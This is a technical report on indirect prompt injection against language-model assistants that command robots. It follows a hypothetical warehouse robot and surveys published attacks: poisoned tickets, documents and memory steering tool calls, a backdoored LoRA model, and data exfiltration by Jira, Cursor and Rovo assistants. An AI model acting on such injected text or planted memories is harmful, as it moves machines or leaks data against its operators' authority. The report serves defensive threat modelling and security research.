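# Indirect prompt injection from language-model operator assistants into robot motion control

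## How an operator assistant turns text into robot motion

An operator assistant is a language-model program that helps a person supervise robots. It reads documents and messages (maintenance tickets, manuals, notes from suppliers), answers questions about them, and in some designs also calls the robot's own software, so a typed request can make a machine move. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in content that the model will later read while working for someone else. An attack that could make an email assistant leak a message can cause unauthorised motion if an operator assistant has a live connection to a vehicle or robot arm.

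Whether injected text can move a robot depends on how the assistant is connected to it. Some assistants for robots and factories have no route from text to motor, so a person reads the answer and acts on it. Others have a complete route, and a few of these can also access documents that outsiders help to write. Research on the attack is new, and much of the robot evidence comes from 2026 preprints, often from simulation, but the builders of these assistants have described the connections in some detail.

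### From ticket to motor

R7 is an invented warehouse robot. Its operator has approved one job, which is to carry tote 14 from Dock A to Bay 3, at up to 0.8 metres per second, before 14:30. R7 recently had a noisy wheel, and the maintenance ticket for the repair contains a message from the vendor who supplied the new part. The operator asks the assistant to check the ticket and start the job if nothing prevents it.

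In a typical message, the vendor reports that the technician replaced the wheel, R7 ran a test lap, and there is no restriction on load or speed. The assistant needs this information, and the vendor is the right party to supply it. However, the operator, not the vendor, has command authority, meaning the right to make R7 act.

A search program finds the ticket, either by its number or by how closely its wording matches the operator's question, and copies its text for the language model. This combination of search and language model is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search ranks passages by relevance and does not record who wrote each sentence unless someone has built it to do so.

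The assistant's software then assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model in one request. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the prompt used by ROSA, an assistant from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It contains, in order, standing instructions about the robot and its surroundings, descriptions of the available tools, a scratchpad for the model's recent plans, and the conversation so far. When the conversation grows too long for the model, ROSA drops old messages. The output of every tool also goes back to the model, so R7's ticket would arrive as a search result.

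The model responds to this prompt with either an answer for the operator or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. This cycle usually repeats several times. In an example from Royce and colleagues, a user asks for a status report. The model calls a general status tool, and ROSA runs the matching Python function and returns the result. The model then requests battery and processor details in parallel before it writes its reply. The user named none of these tools, and the result of the status check shaped the two calls that followed. Using results in this way makes the assistant useful, but it also means that text returned by a tool can influence what the assistant does next.

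The tool call for R7 might name a function that starts a transport job and supply six values: R7, tote 14, Dock A, Bay 3, 0.8 and 14:30. Many recent assistants send such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and software. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025), a paper on manufacturing, explains that a model alone can plan a task for a robot cell in words but needs a standard mechanism to invoke the functions that would carry out the plan. An MCP server advertises its functions, which the assistant can discover while running and call with structured parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a server can offer read-only data, message templates and callable tools. The protocol therefore distinguishes reading from acting, but whatever the assistant reads through it ends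 up in the same prompt from which the model produces its next action.

The call goes to the robot's software, which on many robots is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). ROS 2 connects separate programs called nodes. A node can publish a stream of messages on a named topic, to which other nodes subscribe, or request a service from another node and wait for the response. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) built a nearly minimal version of this chain in *From Prompt to Physical Action*. One node passes the user's words to a node that holds the model. The model outputs a small block of structured text in JSON format, and a control node converts it into a message on the velocity topic of a small wheeled robot. A request to move forward becomes a forward speed of 1.0, a turning rate of 0 and a duration of one second.

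R7's chain is longer because its assistant supplies a destination and leaves the velocities to conventional software. A fleet manager accepts the job, navigation software plans a path around obstacles, and velocity commands are generated only after that. Engineers can put checks in these extra layers. If a model can publish directly to the velocity topic, there is very little software between its commands and the wheels.

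The motion controller comes last. It is the conventional software and hardware that turns an accepted command into motor movement. Many times a second, it compares the wheel's actual speed with the commanded speed and adjusts the current to the motor. Language models are too slow for this work, so the model picks the goal and the controller handles the driving. Royce and colleagues report that their multi-tool exchange takes a few seconds, and *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a 2026 review by Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, found that assistants for heating and ventilation had cycles of seconds to minutes. The controller can hold R7 to 0.8 metres per second whatever the model outputs, but it has no information about whether the operator wanted the trip. Xie and Wei-Kocsis make the same point about ROS, where a well-formed command from a compromised model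 may not set off any alarm in the software below.

In the normal case, the ticket shows no restriction, the tool call matches the approved job, and R7 reaches Bay 3 before 14:30.

### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. Software converts the assembled prompt into a single sequence x₁, …, xₙ, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token given everything before it:

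P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer or tool call is complete. The standing instructions might fill positions 1 to 900, the operator's request 901 to 940, and the vendor's message 941 to 1,100. All three go to the right of the bar in the formula, which doesn't distinguish instructions to follow from information to consider.

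Each message in a ROSA prompt is labelled with a role (system, user or assistant), but the labels reach the model as tokens, just as the content does. Developers can train a model to give more weight to text under some labels than under others. Such training shifts the probabilities of its outputs, sometimes by a lot, but the words in a ticket can still influence them. Developers can't simply remove that influence, because the assistant is only useful to R7's operator if "no restriction on load" and "do not move until inspected" lead to different outputs. Royce and colleagues acknowledge that ROSA's standing instructions work more as heuristics than as definitive rules.

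In his May 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares this with the American telephone network of the 1960s. The signals that controlled a call travelled on the same line as the voices, so a caller could get a free call with a 2,600-hertz whistle. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but such tricks kept working until a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Schneier argues that language models mix data and commands in the same way and that nobody yet knows how to separate them, though he expects a researcher eventually will.

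His argument is about the model, not the software around it. That software can record, outside the token stream, that a passage came from a vendor, and refuse a tool call for that reason. The phone company made a similar fix when it rebuilt the switch without changing the voices.

### Injection, jailbreaks and backdoors

People use "prompt injection" loosely, and for robots the differences affect who can mount an attack and what would stop it.

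In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Schneier's example is a customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to a sale for one dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else. Schneier describes an email assistant that follows instructions in an incoming message and forwards and deletes its owner's mail, when all the owner did was let it read the message. An operator assistant can pick up such instructions from the ticket queue, the manual library or the vendor portal.

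A jailbreak gets a model to produce something that its developers trained it to refuse. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, so a single attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and treats jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection as separate classes. The survey adds that a jailbreak against a robot must also produce a valid series of commands for that particular machine. Jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail to do this, producing plans with logical errors or calls to functions that don't exist.

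Indirect injection against an operator assistant may face neither obstacle. Models haven't learned to refuse an order to drive to another bay, because carrying out such orders is the assistant's job. The assistant also already has the tool descriptions, so the outsider doesn't need to know the robot's command format. The survey's weakest class of attacker has no inside knowledge and interacts with the robot only through voice or text commands. The outsider doesn't quite fit this class, because the author of a ticket doesn't interact with the robot at all.

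A backdoored model has the fault in its weights, because someone has tampered with its training so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Xie and Wei-Kocsis did this with LoRA, a method that adapts an existing model by training a small set of extra parameters, which people then share as a file. Their training sets held about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, in which an innocuous phrase led to the wrong movement whatever the user had asked for. They first trained the model to write a wrong instruction in plain English, but the error did not reliably survive conversion into a command. Training it to write the wrong JSON values instead made the robot move wrongly, both in simulation and on a small physical car.

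That result is about backdoors, but it also shows that bad text inside the model has a physical effect only if it gets into the structured command. An integrator who finds a poisoned LoRA file can delete it, but replacing the model file would not stop indirect injection, which works on a sound model from a reputable supplier.

### What existing assistants read and command

ROSA reads a robot's list of running nodes, messages on topics, parameters, log files, sensor readings and camera images. It is less clear what ROSA can command. Royce and colleagues write that it comes with "downlink" modules for observation only, and that developers must add any "uplink" modules for physical control, but their list of standard tools includes stopping nodes, calling services, setting parameters and starting processes. In one of their demonstrations, a snake-like robot called EELS raises its head through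 an ordinary ROS service call. If a robot exposes motion as a service, a general tool for calling services could presumably move it without an uplink module, unless the developer had blocked the call. Developers can block nodes, topics or services with a blacklist, which ROSA automatically inserts into tools that support one. The model can add entries to the developer's list but not remove them.

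Royce and colleagues added motion tools for their demonstrations on EELS, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot and a simulated wheeled robot. The tool that made Spot stand up published the same message as a joystick button. In one session, ROSA made Spot stand without asking the user to confirm, but asked for confirmation before making it walk forward a metre and turn 15 degrees. This suggests that the confirmation request came from the model and not from a rule in the software. The installer is responsible for emergency stops, detection of people and collision avoidance. The team urges developers to add these safeguards and recommends a switch that gives a human's joystick priority over ROSA's commands.

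*ROS MCP Server*, an open-source connector at version 3.1.2 in September 2026, starts with broader permissions. Its makers advertise that a model can read sensors and robot state, publish to topics, call services and actions (ROS's term for longer tasks that report progress), and set parameters, all without changes to the robot's existing code. Installation adds one standard bridging node. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026) uses the server to connect a model to an unmodified navigation system and adds tools that convert maps, positions and camera images into a form the model can use.

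One of the makers' examples resembles the situation of R7. They connected Anthropic's Claude to a production industrial robot, with the technician manuals as its only reference, and asked it in a single prompt to test the gripper. Claude read the manuals, worked out the robot's message types, ran its own tests and reported the cause of a fault. The example demonstrates the technology's purpose well, but it also puts document reading and physical commands in one session under one model. On their page, the makers list permissions among the features they invite contributors to add. The list may be out of date, since it also includes support for actions, which they say elsewhere on the page that the server already has.

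The nearest real parallel to the R7 job is *Nayantra*, an open-source project for whole fleets. In a forum announcement, its developer, shashank_br, describes how a plain-English request passes through MCP to Open-RMF, a fleet manager, and on to each robot's navigation software. A user can ask it to send one robot to a delivery point and put another on standby. A session notice from Interop SIG (2026), an Open-RMF community group, describes a request to pick up a package at the main door and drop it at the store room, which becomes a multi-step mission in a simulated warehouse. The model dispatches tasks and doesn't set wheel speeds. Nayantra is an early release, and its developer calls the link to real robots functional but still maturing. The announcement does not describe it reading tickets or manuals, but adding that would take little work. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025), a research system on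 ROS, lets developers register document retrieval and robot control in the same toolset.

Commercial copilots have a more limited role. InOrbit's *Bring AI power to robot operations* describes an assistant that analyzes incidents, mission performance, robot health and camera footage, and that staff can also consult from Slack. The page mentions analysis and recommendations but not motion commands. Siemens (2025) says its Industrial Copilot for Operations uses live process and sensor data, documentation, manuals and worker instructions. According to *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*, the copilot explains soldering machines' error codes in plain language at the company's electronics factory in Erlangen and suggests fixes from manuals and spare-part lists. A false statement in one of those manuals could still cause harm, but only if a technician believed it.

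### Four degrees of authority

The review by Neubauer and colleagues provides a scale for these differences. It sorts 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating and ventilation, published between 2023 and March 2026, by who is responsible for the physical result. The scale applies to robots with little change.

| Degree | What the model does | In R7's warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Makes a recommendation; a person decides and acts | The assistant reports that the ticket shows no restriction, and the operator starts the job at the fleet console |
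| Drafts for review | Produces code, a report or a set of values; a person reviews it before anything runs | The assistant fills in the transport order, and the operator reads it and sends it |
| Acts on low-risk matters | Issues commands with immediate effect where the stakes are low | The assistant changes the order of jobs waiting in the queue |
| Acts on high-risk matters | Issues commands with direct safety implications, without human oversight | The assistant starts R7 in an aisle where people walk |

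InOrbit's assistant and the Siemens copilot at Erlangen advise operators. Siemens also sells its copilot as a tool for generating automation code. That use counts as drafting for review as long as an engineer checks the code before it reaches a machine. ROSA with motion tools, ROS MCP Server and Nayantra can all command a robot, and the stakes depend on which robot they control.

Neubauer and colleagues found no study in which a model acted alone on high-risk matters. In four studies, a model acted alone on low-risk matters, all in comfort or advisory settings. They interpret the gap as restraint by researchers, which seems fair for buildings. The gap is weaker evidence about robots, because the review deliberately excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations, the forms in which a tool like ROS MCP Server would reach the public. A wrong temperature setting also takes a while to bother anyone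 and a person can reverse it, whereas a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers four metres in five seconds.

Low-risk and high-risk actions are harder to tell apart when a machine moves. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" can be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The same tool call can therefore shift from the third degree to the fourth as the surroundings change, even if the model's permissions stay the same. R7's assistant starts the transport job itself after reading the ticket. That counts as low-risk only while equipment the model cannot control limits R7's speed and stops it in front of people.

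## Where untrusted text crosses into command authority

In R7's warehouse, a vendor can write in the ticket and the operator can order the robot to move. These rights stay separate until the assistant reads the ticket and issues a tool call. Engineers look for points where this can happen with a threat model, which combines a diagram of how data moves through the system with a list of what an attacker could do at each point. They usually make one during design, before there is anything to test.

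In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) present a threat model for a robot that takes its plans from a language model. To their knowledge, it is the first to show network attacks, attacks on machine vision and attacks on the language model in one diagram that extends to physical movement. The analysis was done on paper, without experiments on a robot.

### One robot, two boundaries, six crossings

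The modelled system has a ground robot, an edge server (a computer that coordinates the robot) and a language model that an outside company runs in the cloud. The edge server runs five programs. A user interface takes the operator's request, and a second program converts camera images and sensor data into a description of the scene. A prompt builder combines the request and the scene description with stored instructions and the state of the task. An interaction manager sends the prompt to the cloud model and receives a plan. An orchestrator turns the plan into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link. Three data stores on the server hold session memory, available skills, and standing instructions with their safety rules.

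A trust boundary is a line where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted part and needs a check. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one around the edge server and another around the robot. The operator, the cloud model, the physical surroundings, an external camera and outside information services all lie beyond both lines. The team examines six crossings:

- operator and edge server
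- edge server and cloud model
- external camera and edge server
- outside services and the planning software
- edge server and robot
- robot and surroundings

The cloud model's plans count as untrusted advice and may be unsafe even without an attacker. Attackers start with no privileged access to the computers. Tampering with the model's training is out of scope, which excludes backdoors like the one Xie and Wei-Kocsis built.

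The team checked each crossing for threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of its six threat classes. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the examples are from R7's warehouse.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | A stranger logs in as the operator |
| Tampering | Maliciously changing data | Someone alters a transport order on its way to R7 |
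| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No log shows who set the destination |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | An outsider obtains the warehouse map |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | A flood of requests keeps R7 idle |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one was not given | A vendor who may only write tickets gets R7 to move |

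Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each class of threat with the property it violates, such as authentication for spoofing and integrity for tampering. Prompt injection does not fit the scheme neatly. Nagaraja and colleagues mostly classify it as tampering, but R7's vendor may be authorised to write in the ticket, so there may be no unauthorised change to stored data. For an operator assistant, "elevation of privilege" better describes how the vendor gains the ability to affect the robot.

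Two of the identified gaps are in the orchestrator. It passes on speeds and waypoints without checking that they are within a safe range. It also runs skills outside the mission's scope, because no program checks the model's requests against that scope. Both gaps are in the architecture shown in the diagram, and a particular product may have closed them. The architecture also has no tamper-evident logs, so accident investigators could not trace a movement back to the operator, the plan, a sensor or the network.

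### Three attack chains

The team then follows three attacks across several crossings. The shortest is a direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user types a crafted instruction, the cloud model returns an unsafe plan, and the orchestrator sends it to the robot. The attack succeeds only if the instruction gets in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and no later check stops it. Published jailbreaks of robots support this chain.

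Another attack starts with text or a doctored image in view of the external camera. The vision program converts the camera feed into a scene description, which the model may then treat as an instruction. This could change the robot's whole plan, whereas the same trick would cause an older vision system to mislabel an object.

The attack chain closest to an operator assistant begins at an outside service, such as a knowledge base. The edge server can call this service and see the reply, but the attack uses the other route, in which the cloud model calls the service while working on an answer, through software that the model's provider runs.

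An attacker who controls the service prepares an entry that falsely reports a change in the site's safety rules. During ordinary planning, the interaction manager sends the cloud model a prompt, and the model queries the service. The provider's software adds the poisoned reply to the model's input. The model writes a plan that fits the false rule and returns it in the usual format. The orchestrator converts the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out.

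The edge server sends out a prompt and receives a plan. It has no record that the model consulted an outside source, so it cannot inspect that source's reply or label its origin. Nagaraja and colleagues count the exchange between the model and the source as a crossing, although it never passes through the boundary around the server. The published attack they cite for it, by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, involved ordinary software applications, so their account of the last step, from plan to movement, relies on the diagram.

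The harm also depends on the robot's tools. If navigation software always avoids obstacles and no tool can switch that off, a plan built on a false rule about obstacles may change very little, though obstacle avoidance would not block a false destination. An integrator can make the outside source visible by having the assistant's own software fetch every document, but the text still reaches the model.

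### The same diagram for an operator assistant

The robot in this model occasionally consults outside services, whereas an operator assistant spends much of its time reading. The adaptation below, which is original to this report, replaces the single outside service with five sources of text and adds who can write to each. No work cited here has tested this adaptation.

| Source | Who can write to it |
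|---|---|
| Ticket system | Operators, technicians and vendors, plus any email sender if the system turns messages into tickets |
| Document store | Staff, and indirectly the manufacturers and contractors whose manuals they upload |
| Vendor mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Chat | Operators, colleagues and contractors in shared channels, and indirectly anyone whose text they paste |
| Robot logs | The robot's programs, and indirectly anyone who supplies a label, file name or job name that those programs record |

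The boundary also has to move so that it separates each source from the prompt, even when both are on the same computer, because for prompt injection, who wrote the text matters more than who owns the database. Nagaraja and colleagues draw a single boundary around programs under common administrative control, so a ticket system on the company's own server could count as trusted.

This also makes the attack easier. To put text in a ticket, an outsider may need only the access that the company intentionally gives its vendors, whereas poisoning a knowledge base requires controlling or compromising the service.

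The chat box can contain both the operator's own request, which carries command authority, and a pasted vendor message, which does not. The original threat model includes a similar case, in which a user uploads a file with hidden instructions that have no effect until the model processes them. Robot logs look trustworthy because a machine wrote them, but they can contain a stranger's words, such as the text on a scanned label.

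### Three changes to R7's job

R7's approved job ends at Bay 3 and has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, below R7's own assumed limit of 1.2 metres per second. Suppose the vendor, or someone who has taken over the vendor's account, adds text to the ticket that leads the assistant to change one value in its tool call.

| Change | Within R7's limits? | Within the approved job? | Result without further checks |
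|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 5 replaces Bay 3 | Yes | No | R7 delivers to the wrong bay |
| Speed rises to 1.0 m/s | Yes | No | R7 drives 25% faster than the operator allowed |
| Speed rises to 2.0 m/s | No | No | R7 refuses the job or slows to its own limit |

The middle columns use the distinction between safe and authorised actions from *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026). *AuthGuard-R* sets S(s, a) = 1 when action a is safe for a robot in state s. It defines Π_M(s, t) as the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t, so an action is authorised when a ∈ Π_M(s, t). An action can pass either test and fail the other. In the paper's example, a hospital robot reads a printed notice that redirects its delivery to another nurse station. The new route is safe whether the notice is genuine, malicious or out of date, but the operator approved only the original station.

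The first crossing occurs when the search program copies R7's ticket into the prompt. The copied text has no provenance label, a record kept outside the model that these sentences came from a vendor. Without one, later programs cannot treat the vendor's words differently from the operator's.

Next, the model turns the prompt into a tool call with six values. There is no rule for which sources may set which value. Chepuri and Srivastava propose one for each field. Under their rules, only an operator or supervisor may normally set the destination or the object, while trusted sensors may update the robot's position. Retrieved documents and the model itself may supply observations but may not change the mission. Even if the ticket is labeled, the software cannot tell from the label which sentence led the model to output "Bay 5". It can avoid that problem by copying the destination from the operator's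 approval and ignoring the model's value.

The tool call then goes to the fleet manager. Bay 5 exists, R7 is free, and the assistant's account has permission to create jobs, so the request looks normal. The system lacks an authorization gate, which would check whether an action is part of what the operator approved, for example in a digitally signed mission. The gate would stop all three changes, provided the approval is specific enough. An approval that named only "a delivery from Dock A" would still allow a delivery to Bay 5.

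There should be a safety gate between the fleet manager and the robot, and it should take the robot's surroundings into account. R7's fixed speed limit is a crude version of this gate, and it affects only the request for 2.0 metres per second. If R7 refuses the job, the tote stays at Dock A. If R7 instead slows to 1.2, it still drives 50% faster than the 0.8 the operator allowed, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The limit would be working as designed, but R7 would drive faster than if the request had been for 1.0.

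Finally, R7 reports that it has finished. In the Bay 5 case this is true, and the log shows a successful delivery. No record links the movement to an approval and to the text in the model's prompt. The operator may not learn of the change until somebody looks for tote 14 in Bay 3.

Banning all influence from the vendor would be too strict, because the vendor might report that the new wheel cannot take more than 0.5 metres per second, and the assistant should then slow R7 down. The system could let outside text restrict the approved job but never extend it. An attacker could still keep the robot idle with false warnings, which Chepuri and Srivastava list as a separate attack. In a warehouse, an idle robot is usually less harmful than one that goes beyond its approved job, though perhaps not in a hospital.

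### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights for someone who lacks them. Hardy's short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, tells a nearly true story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its permission to overwrite the billing records.

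Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having both its own permissions and the user's, with no way to specify which applied to a given file. His remedy is a capability, an object that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing records without already having access to them.

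R7's assistant is in a similar position, because it acts on a stranger's words with the operator's rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines this form of the problem as one in which injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that with a language model the doubt is about what the party it serves intended, whereas in the traditional case it is about which party the deputy serves. R7's operator, for example, did ask the assistant to read the ticket and act on it.

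*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a logged-in user gets an agent to reach something that the agent may access but the user may not. The difference matters for the choice of defence, because restricting the agent to the user's own permissions would prevent the attack in this narrower sense.

That restriction would not protect R7. The operator is allowed to send R7 to Bay 5 on another day, so (operator, Bay 5) ∈ R and the request passes. The check should reject (vendor, Bay 5), but to test that pair, the software needs a record that the prompt contained a vendor's text.

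In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. He recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If this rule were applied to the letter, R7's assistant could not start any job after reading the vendor's message, even the approved one. The operator would have to start it, and the assistant would be back to giving advice.

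David C also suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. If R7's tool accepts any bay and any speed, the attacker can make all three changes. If the tool can only start a job that the operator has already approved in full, the attacker can at worst start it at a bad moment or prevent it from starting. A narrower tool limits the damage even if the model is just as easy to mislead.

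### How memory makes one injection recur

The changes described so far each affect a single job, but an assistant that saves notes between sessions can repeat the mistake in later jobs. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how injected content could enter the session memory or corrupt the stored instructions. The prompt builder would then retrieve that content in later planning cycles, even if the attacker had no further access.

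Suppose R7's assistant reads a poisoned ticket on Monday and saves a note that deliveries from Dock A now go to Bay 5. On Thursday, the operator requests a delivery from Dock A without naming a bay. The software finds the note and adds it to the prompt, and the assistant sends R7 to Bay 5, even if someone deleted the ticket on Tuesday.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide this attack into three stages. The assistant must save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. Each stage has a value of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the whole attack succeeds only when

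I_inj × I_ret × I_use = 1

The attacker in the study controlled a document but could not see or edit the assistant's memory, and took no part in the later conversation. The study tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, 200 of which targeted an agent's tool use. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 tool-related cases. Once an assistant had retrieved a poisoned memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. These tests used general-purpose assistants in a simulated software environment, with no robots.

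A saved note may also be hard to recognise. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that memory software may summarise or rewrite what it stores, so the note need not repeat the planted text. The vendor's sentence could return as a remark about the operator's preferences. *MemoryDojo* (2026) extends the problem to a series of sessions, in which planted text from one tool result can enter memory and its effects can accumulate.

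Memory is also a weak spot in the original diagram. The session store lies inside the edge server's boundary, and the main analysis covers data that crosses a boundary, so reading an old note does not count as a crossing. The version for operator assistants should count it as one and add the missing check, a provenance label that stays with the note, so that a summary of a vendor's message is still treated as coming from the vendor.

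### What a threat model cannot show

A threat model can also miss threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students work in teams to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. On average, the teams overlooked 64–69% of the threats that expert assessors considered applicable, and 19–24% of the threats they reported were incorrect. Specialists might do better than students who were new to the method, but a threat's absence from the list is still weak evidence that the system doesn't have it.

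Even a complete list would not show how likely an attack is or how often anyone attempts one. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) treats finding threats and ranking them as separate steps. To rank threats, *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possible damage in a particular deployment and judges its likelihood using attack trees, which break an attack into the conditions it needs. The results depend on analysts' inputs. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which assigns risk scores to language-model systems, states that its scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgment and may vary between assessors.

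For R7, the probability that a particular ticket causes unauthorised motion is a product of three quantities:

P(motion) = P(planted text reaches the model) × P(altered tool call, given that text) × P(no check stops the call, given that it is altered)

Experiments can estimate the second quantity for a given model and set of attacks, and engineers can test the third on their own equipment. Nagaraja and colleagues name validation on a physical robot as a next step, which would help with both. The first depends on how many people with access to the tickets want to move a robot and would try this method, so a company would need records of real attempts to estimate it.

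## Demonstrations against assistants in use

Since 2023, researchers have tested how search assistants, help-desk software, coding agents and a home-control assistant respond to text planted for them to read. Most of these products aren't connected to physical machines, but they assemble prompts and issue tool calls in much the same way as R7's assistant. A few of the demonstrations ended with a command to a pump, a boiler or a window.

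### Web pages and email

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, soon after companies began connecting chatbots to search engines and email. They sorted attacks by how the injected text reaches the model and what damage it does. An attacker can email the text or place it on a web page or in a documentation file for a search program to retrieve, or a user can paste it in without realising what it contains. The damage includes stolen data, fraud, false summaries and loss of service.

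The main real product in their tests was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. In a sidebar of Microsoft's browser, it could read whatever page the user had open. The team hid instructions in pages on their own computer so that no one else would encounter them. In one session, a team member playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, began asking personal questions, and later used the person's name to persuade them to follow a link. The hidden instructions gave it a goal but did not script the conversation. Bing Chat normally ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not do so when similar text was in a page it read.

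The team tested attacks on tools without using real accounts, on an assistant they built with mock email, an address book and a memory. After reading a planted email, the assistant forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts. In another test, it saved part of the planted text as a note. After a reset, it again behaved as the attacker intended when the user asked it to read its notes.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was harder to manipulate. The attack worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs, where Copilot's software chooses which pieces of code the model sees. An attack through R7's ticket would similarly depend on what else the search program put in the prompt. Greshake and colleagues presented worked examples, which show that the attack is possible but do not measure how often it succeeds.

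### Support tickets

A help desk gives outsiders a legitimate way to send text to a company's assistant. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system for support teams. The attacker had only a customer's right to submit a ticket. A support engineer then processed the ticket with Claude Sonnet, which was connected to Jira through Atlassian's MCP server. The assistant collected internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

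The team, from the security company Cato Networks, also described but did not demonstrate a scenario similar to the one involving R7's vendor. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager later uses the assistant to answer it, the assistant adds a misleading link to every open ticket.

Waizel and colleagues do not mention a fix by Atlassian. They recommend a rule that blocks or flags tool calls that create, add or edit something, and Cato's own product can enforce it. The same kind of rule would protect R7, but blocking every call that creates a transport job would also prevent the assistant from starting the approved job.

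According to Snyk (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack in August 2025 on Cursor, a coding agent connected to Jira. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often link their support mailbox to Jira, so an email from anyone automatically becomes a ticket. An attacker may therefore not need an account. In the routine workflow the security writer Liran Tal describes, a developer asks Cursor to work on a ticket and Cursor fetches its description and comments. In the demonstration, the ticket led Cursor to search the company's code for credentials and send them to an outside website.

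PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which works across Jira and the document store Confluence. The planted text was in a document that the user uploaded before asking Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searched both systems as asked, attached what it found to a web address that the attacker controlled, and opened the address. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The user uploads the document and makes a request, but nobody has to approve the step that leaks the data.

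The leak occurred even when the organisation had switched off web search, because Rovo could still open web addresses with another tool. ROSA's general tool for calling services raises the same concern for robots, since switching off a feature called "motion" may leave another way to move the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that customers had no patch to install against the document attack and could only limit which apps and groups used Rovo. Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw involving a link on its own servers in July.

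Willison calls the ingredients of such attacks the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. R7's attacker needs only the untrusted content and a tool that starts jobs. A robot could therefore still go to the wrong bay even if the company blocked every way to send data out.

### Industrial compliance documents

Assistants also write documents that people in factories act on. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested six of these writing tasks, including summaries of chemical hazards, quality-control reports, customs records and maintenance work orders. The harm in this study was a false document, and no machine was connected.

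The corpus had 30 synthetic documents, five for each task, which the team reviewed by hand for realism. Five models turned the documents into structured records. The planted text was meant to make a model ignore part of its instructions, omit information, replace a true value with a false one, break the required format, or leak something confidential. It was hidden in the source document or added to the end of the prompt. A program then searched each output for signs that the attack had worked.

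Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% when the injected text was in the document, which more closely resembles a poisoned ticket, and 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt. Success depended more on the choice of model than on the task.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
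| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

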